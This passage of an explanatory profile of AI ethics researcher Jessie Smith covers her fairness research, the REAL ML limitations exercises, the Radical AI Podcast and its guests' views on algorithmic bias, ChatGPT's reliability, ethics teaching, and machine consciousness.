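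The engineers liked their legal teams, who joined early and gave clear answers. One engineer wanted equally clear fairness guidelines. Smith found that several metrics can be equally suitable, which suggests that such guidelines will be difficult to produce. Yan and colleagues also doubt that companies could put such rigid rules into practice. Clear rules would also be the easiest kind to turn into a checklist.

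The researchers spoke only to technical staff, and people who volunteer for such interviews may care more about fairness than their colleagues do. If so, 10% may be too high an estimate of the time engineers in general spend on it.

### Admitting what a study can't show

An imperfect evaluation is more useful if the people who made it explain its weaknesses. Smith had already worked on this problem, for researchers rather than companies, during an internship at Microsoft. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) is a set of exercises that help machine-learning researchers describe the limitations of their own studies. It has four steps:

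1. Consider where limitations come from. They may be due to constraints such as a lack of time, surprises such as a failed experiment, or the researchers' own decisions. Then read through seven common types, such as results that don't generalise or that other people can't reproduce.
2. List the study's limitations on a worksheet, with the source and type of each.
3. For each one, write down what the researchers could have done instead, with the pros and cons, and what different readers need to know about it.
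4. Draft a limitations section from these notes.

The first two steps take about 45 minutes and the others at least another hour. A researcher who had tested only the top five places in the invented playlists, for example, would list that cut-off as a decision that affects robustness, meaning how easily a small change would alter the result. Little-known artists have none of the top five places, one of the top eight (12.5%) and three of all ten (30%), so anyone reusing the test would need to know how much the cut-off affects the result.

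Thirty researchers helped develop the exercises. Twenty worked through successive versions in interviews, each using a paper they had already made public. Six more, who knew machine learning but specialised in areas such as psychology or research ethics, commented on the design. The last four used a nearly final version on unpublished papers, without help. The interviews led to some changes. For example, the exercises now begin with sources, because people who saw the list of types first stuck too closely to its examples.

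All four people in the final test agreed or strongly agreed that they felt better prepared to write about the limitations of their research. This is weak evidence because the participants came from the designers' own institutions or were close collaborators, and nobody checked whether their papers improved. Smith and colleagues say a larger evaluation is needed.

Better exercises may not help much if researchers are afraid to use the results. More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few or too many. Another had left out possible harms to society because other papers in the field didn't discuss them. Someone writing a fairness report for a product manager might feel similar pressure. Participants suggested giving reviewers a version of the exercises to help them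 judge limitations more consistently. Nobody yet knows how reviewers would react to more candid papers.

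## What did the Radical AI podcast stand for, and what has Smith said about AI harms?

Pragmatic fairness takes many of a company's constraints as given. The podcast Smith co-hosted during her doctorate spent more time on who sets those constraints and who they hurt.

Smith met Dylan Doyle-Burke in early 2020 at the FAccT conference in Barcelona. Doyle-Burke was a former minister studying for a doctorate in religious studies, and later moved to information science at Boulder. In *Changemakers*, a joint written interview from later that year, they said they had started the podcast because they were frustrated with universities and the technology industry. Doyle-Burke had felt shut out of technical circles as a humanities scholar, and Smith had faced sexism and ageism. They looked for a podcast on AI ethics that featured people outside the mainstream, couldn't find one and decided to make one.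 Smith told The Good Robot that they also started it because the podcasts that did mention ethics often came from large technology companies and, she thought, were often "ethics washing", talking about ethics while avoiding the important issues.

The hosts began work in March and launched The Radical AI Podcast in mid-April 2020. They thought the pandemic helped the podcast by keeping people at home and raising new questions about AI. In their New Year special, *2020 Hindsight*, they reported 50 regular episodes and almost 40,000 downloads, which is roughly 1,000 a week.

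By 2022 the hosts were publishing about one interview a month. The last interview, with the philosopher Johnathan Flowers, compared Twitter with its rival Mastodon and appeared on 26 April 2023. A farewell episode followed on 9 August. The hosts wrote in its description on The Radical AI Podcast's feed that the podcast had "unfortunately reached its end" and thanked their listeners, but gave no reason for stopping. They had made about 90 episodes.

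### What the hosts meant by "radical"

The hosts started from the premise that AI, as currently designed and used, is often harmful. In the New Year special, they said that organisations often use AI to cover up the symptoms of a discriminatory society, and that AI sometimes causes those symptoms.

They were more cautious about defining "radical". In *Jessie Smith co-designing AI* (Byford and Smith, 2020), an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast published that November, Smith said the word had its historical roots in the Black radical tradition. She and Doyle-Burke didn't want to take it over with a definition of their own, so they asked every guest for one. Her provisional answer was that radical work gets to the root of problems of power and oppression. The podcast's logo, a robot hand holding a plant, refers to the word's origin. (Smith called this origin Greek, but "radical" comes from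 the Latin *radix*, meaning root.)

The guests' answers had little in common. One chose the word "kindness". A Black woman said that simply existing in the field felt radical because so few researchers looked like her. Another guest distrusted people who insisted too hard that their work was radical, and compared the word to "disruptive", which the technology industry had used until it lost its meaning. After 50 interviews, the hosts suggested that the idea's power might come from its variety of meanings.

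The hosts' choice of guests shows more clearly what they stood for. In *Changemakers* they said they wanted to feature people the field had marginalised, including people of colour, women and LGBTQIA people. In the first two months they interviewed Ruha Benjamin about racism in technology, Abeba Birhane about "algorithmic colonization" and Timnit Gebru about racial representation. Later episodes covered disability, caste, Indigenous approaches to AI and the censorship of LGBTQIA content. But they also invited people from industry, including a principal at the consultancy PwC and two analysts who discussed why companies' AI projects fail. The hosts told listeners they did not necessarily endorse their guests' views.

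The hosts had planned to build a community, but found that many activists and researchers already belonged to one and had been telling these stories for years. During the first year, they came to see their job as helping more people hear them. They also said that, as white academics, they should not be at the centre of the conversation, while admitting that this was awkward for two people hosting a podcast.

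One Apple Podcasts reviewer was usually wary of AI ethics because so much of it was about technocratic ideas of "fairness" and "transparency", but thought this podcast was worth the risk. Fairness and transparency were two of the main subjects of Smith's research.

### Two guests on power and bias

The early Radical AI Podcast episode *Racism and Sexism in AI Technology?* (29 April 2020) features Sarah Myers West, then a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. West argued that AI systems mostly classify things using data that reflect existing inequalities, and so tend to reproduce and amplify those inequalities. She also described who was building the systems. She and her colleagues had found, in research for the report *Discriminating Systems*, that women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences and that more than 80% of AI professors were men.

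West warned against looking for both the problem and the solution in the technology. Her example was facial recognition that works badly on people of colour. To use invented numbers, suppose a system fails to recognise 20% of Black people and 5% of white people, and engineers cut the figure for Black people to 5%. The system is now fair by a common metric. But if immigration officers use it to find people to deport, they will find more Black people than before.

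The metric isn't wrong, but nobody can use it to decide whether officers should have the system at all. West also pointed out that companies can turn a tool designed to help disabled people into a surveillance tool. A fairness test the designers ran for the first use may be little help in judging the second.

Smith wanted developers to involve affected communities much earlier, and to pay people for their time and travel. She doubted that companies would police themselves, and thought holding them to account would take regulation, protest and organising.

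When the hosts asked West what "radical" meant, she said it meant transforming society to make it fairer. But she didn't want people to see her work as extreme, because she thought such change should feel like common sense. Smith afterwards called this "spot on" and said that she and Doyle-Burke were trying to normalize ideas that people shy away from. Doyle-Burke also worried that people stop listening when an idea is too far outside their comfort zone.

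Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, came on the podcast in March 2023 to discuss her book *More than a Glitch*. According to MIT Media Lab's *Meredith Broussard* (2023), an announcement of a talk about the book, she argues that racism, sexism and ableism may be part of how a system works, rather than minor glitches that someone can find and patch. She calls the neutrality of technology a myth.

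The difference matters for the kind of work Smith does. If a job site shows women worse vacancies because of a coding mistake, an engineer can fix it and check the salary gap again. If the site has learned from decades of employers' preferences, the code may be working as intended, and someone has to decide whether the site should keep following those preferences. Kiva's staff faced a similar decision about lenders who avoided certain borrowers.

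### ChatGPT, and trusting it anyway

The Radical AI Podcast covered ChatGPT twice in early 2023, a few months after its release. In January, the technologist Deep Dhillon explained how it worked. In an episode published on 1 March, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and Smith's adviser, Casey Fiesler, discussed its limitations.

Bender explained that developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. She and her co-authors had called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together according to probability without understanding them. She was also concerned about the people who had to deal with its mistakes. She had seen archivists and medical librarians report on social media that people were asking them to track down information ChatGPT had provided.

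Fiesler had asked ChatGPT to compare cars, and its answer included the claim that the Volkswagen Taos didn't come with all-wheel drive. When she looked this up with a search engine, she could see whether the information came from Volkswagen's own site. ChatGPT gave no source, so a user would have to check every statement separately. Chatbots can now search the web and often link to sources, which makes checking easier.

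In the discussion afterwards, Smith compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the internet. She had seen the comparison on Twitter; it comes from a February 2023 essay by the writer Ted Chiang. She said the system was designed to produce something that seemed like the correct answer, which is different from answering the question.

Smith also admitted on a podcast about AI ethics that she had tried ChatGPT, found its answers "scarily accurate" and totally trusted them, although experts like Bender and Fiesler were telling people to be wary. The admission was honest, but it is a problem for one of her main arguments, that people who understand a technology are better able to protect themselves from it.

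### What users can do

Smith made that argument most fully in an undated interview with The Good Robot, while she was an intern at Microsoft Research. She said that education was "synonymous with power". About two years earlier, she had learned that Google personalises its search results, which she had always assumed were neutral. She compared this to visiting a library where someone sends you to one section and never mentions the 20 other floors.

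She thought that users who understood how a platform used their data could change their privacy settings, leave or demand something better. She wanted schools to teach children how algorithms work, and wished somebody had explained what would happen to her data when she joined Facebook at the start of high school. She also wanted platforms to explain themselves. TikTok had shown her videos about how it chose what to put in her feed. She considered them a good start but suspected they were incomplete and perhaps not entirely honest.

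These are sensible suggestions, but they help some people more than others. A musician who dislikes how a streaming service ranks songs can't leave as easily as someone who dislikes TikTok's feed can delete the app, because the musician may lose most of their audience.

Smith went further and blamed a lack of education for every technology scandal of the previous 20 years or so. This is too strong. Other things she said in the same interview point to different causes, including that companies build technology for profit and end up exploiting people, sometimes intentionally, and that lobbyists work full time to confuse members of Congress. People who profit from a harm may already understand it. Teaching them about it wouldn't give them a reason to stop, although teaching everyone else might make it harder for them to continue.

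She did not think any technology could be good for everyone. She thought a good one would make clear whom it might not suit, let people make informed decisions and take human wellbeing into account.

### What engineers should ask

Smith advised engineers to ask "why" as well as "how". In Datacast's *AI Ethics, Open Data, and Recommendations Fairness with Jessie Smith*, recorded in the second year of her doctorate, she criticised "solutionism", the belief that every problem has a solution and that technology is the best one. As an undergraduate, she was the technologist in a philosophy-based research group studying the harms of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. She told Datacast that engineers should assume every design has consequences and find out who their trade-offs will harm.

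The Good Robot's hosts presented their interview as a discussion of the tension between Silicon Valley's speed and the slower pace of ethics work. Smith's main comment on this was that her data science class had urged students to make everything faster, while her ethics class had told them not to. She did not say how fast companies should go, but she objected to a common argument for going ahead, "if I don't make it, somebody else will". She replied that refusing might stop others from making it, and that nothing about the future of technology was inevitable.

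Whether she is right depends on how hard the engineer is to replace. A company can easily replace one of a hundred web developers, but it may have to delay or abandon a project if the few people who know how to build it refuse. When engineers all do the work because they assume someone else would, they also help make that assumption true.

She told Byford it was sad that asking users what they wanted seemed such a strange idea. She and Sonboli had already interviewed people who receive recommendations. Next she planned to ask musicians and other creators what they wanted, and then to take the two groups' conflicting wishes to engineers, with "one businessman in the room" to remind everyone that the company had to make money. Her later research was close to this plan.

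In the same conversation, she hoped to take power away from "the Mark Zuckerbergs and the Jeff Bezoses" and let people decide what they wanted from technology. That would be a much bigger change than her research plan. If the person from the business side can overrule the others, the users are only advisers. They may improve the product, as the creators and dating-app users in her focus groups might have done, but they can't decide whether it should exist.

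### Teaching ethics with the code

Smith's views on teaching also go back to those two classes. About 30 other students learned to scrape websites with her, and she realised they weren't taking the ethics class. When ethics is taught in a separate course, even a compulsory one, people can use a technique for months before anyone tells them how it might do harm.

She therefore wanted ethics to run through the whole computer science curriculum. In summer 2020 she tried this in an introductory programming course at Boulder. Students learning to put data in a table also discussed how data can be subjective and how companies exploit it. They wrote a program for a self-driving car that had to choose whom to save, instead of one that ticked off a shopping list.

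Smith told Byford that the students learned exactly as much coding as in the ordinary version and loved the real-life examples. That is encouraging, but it is a teacher's account of her own course, and she didn't mention any test comparing the two versions. The self-driving car is also an unusually dramatic example. Most of these students will never program a car to choose between victims, but many will have to decide what data an app should collect.

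She wanted students to practise "ethical speculation", which means thinking, before they build a technology, about how people might misuse it and what might go wrong by accident. Her examples included algorithms that predict someone's gender or sexuality. She said computer scientists should at least learn not to be evil, though she wasn't asking them to be saviours.

Smith told The Good Robot that she didn't teach students what was right and wrong, or tell them all to be utilitarians. She wanted them to understand how their work affected other people and then decide for themselves. But in her courses she did teach that no technology is neutral, citing the political theorist Langdon Winner, and she ended by telling students that they had the power to change the world and should use it.

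Smith acknowledged a debate about whether ordinary computer scientists should study ethics or whether universities should instead train a smaller group of experts in both subjects. She favoured teaching all computer scientists, because they have so much power. Her later interviews with practitioners give some support to both sides. An engineer who knows no ethics may not notice a problem, but one who has taken a short course may still confuse individual fairness with group fairness and need a specialist's help.

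### Conscious machines and existential risk

Robot consciousness was a recurring theme on *Sci-Fi IRL*, a show about science fiction and technology ethics that Smith started in 2019 with Shamika Goddard, a fellow doctoral student. Smith told Byford in 2020 that she didn't think the subject was quite relevant yet, and that it might become relevant in five, ten or 50 years, or never. She was more interested in who is responsible when technology causes harm.

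Smith said in the interview that, as far as anyone knew, no AI was conscious yet. When Byford later asked whether AI could be conscious, Smith said yes, because people haven't agreed on what it means for humans to be conscious, and until they do, nobody can say that an AI system is not. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rule out machine consciousness, but it doesn't establish that it is possible, and it would also prevent anyone from saying that a system is conscious.

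She suggested that a machine that taught itself to do something harmful should in theory be accountable, but nobody can send an AI to jail. She mentioned the self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 (it was Uber's, though she said Lyft), where people had wondered whether to blame the driver or a malfunction. She also asked whether robots have rights as humans do, and said she had no answer. The podcast had interviewed Birhane about robot rights and the anthropologist Beth Singler about AI consciousness that year.

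Artificial general intelligence, existential risk and alignment do not appear in the episode titles that Podm8 lists for May to August 2020 or that Metacast lists from April 2021 to the end of the podcast. The closest match is a June 2021 episode, "What are we Optimizing for?", about measuring human wellbeing. One guest was Jonathan Stray, a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who had written about aligning AI with human values.

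In her conversation with Byford, Smith mentioned robots "wanting to kill society" while discussing machines that change as they learn, and added, "I'm adamantly against that view of AI." She didn't explain whether she thought AI turning against humanity was impossible, unlikely or a distraction from other problems, and the remark is too brief to count as a position on existential risk.

When Byford asked for her pessimistic view of the future, Smith said that without intervention from ethics and the social sciences, AI would perpetuate racism, sexism and other forms of oppression until nobody could solve them.
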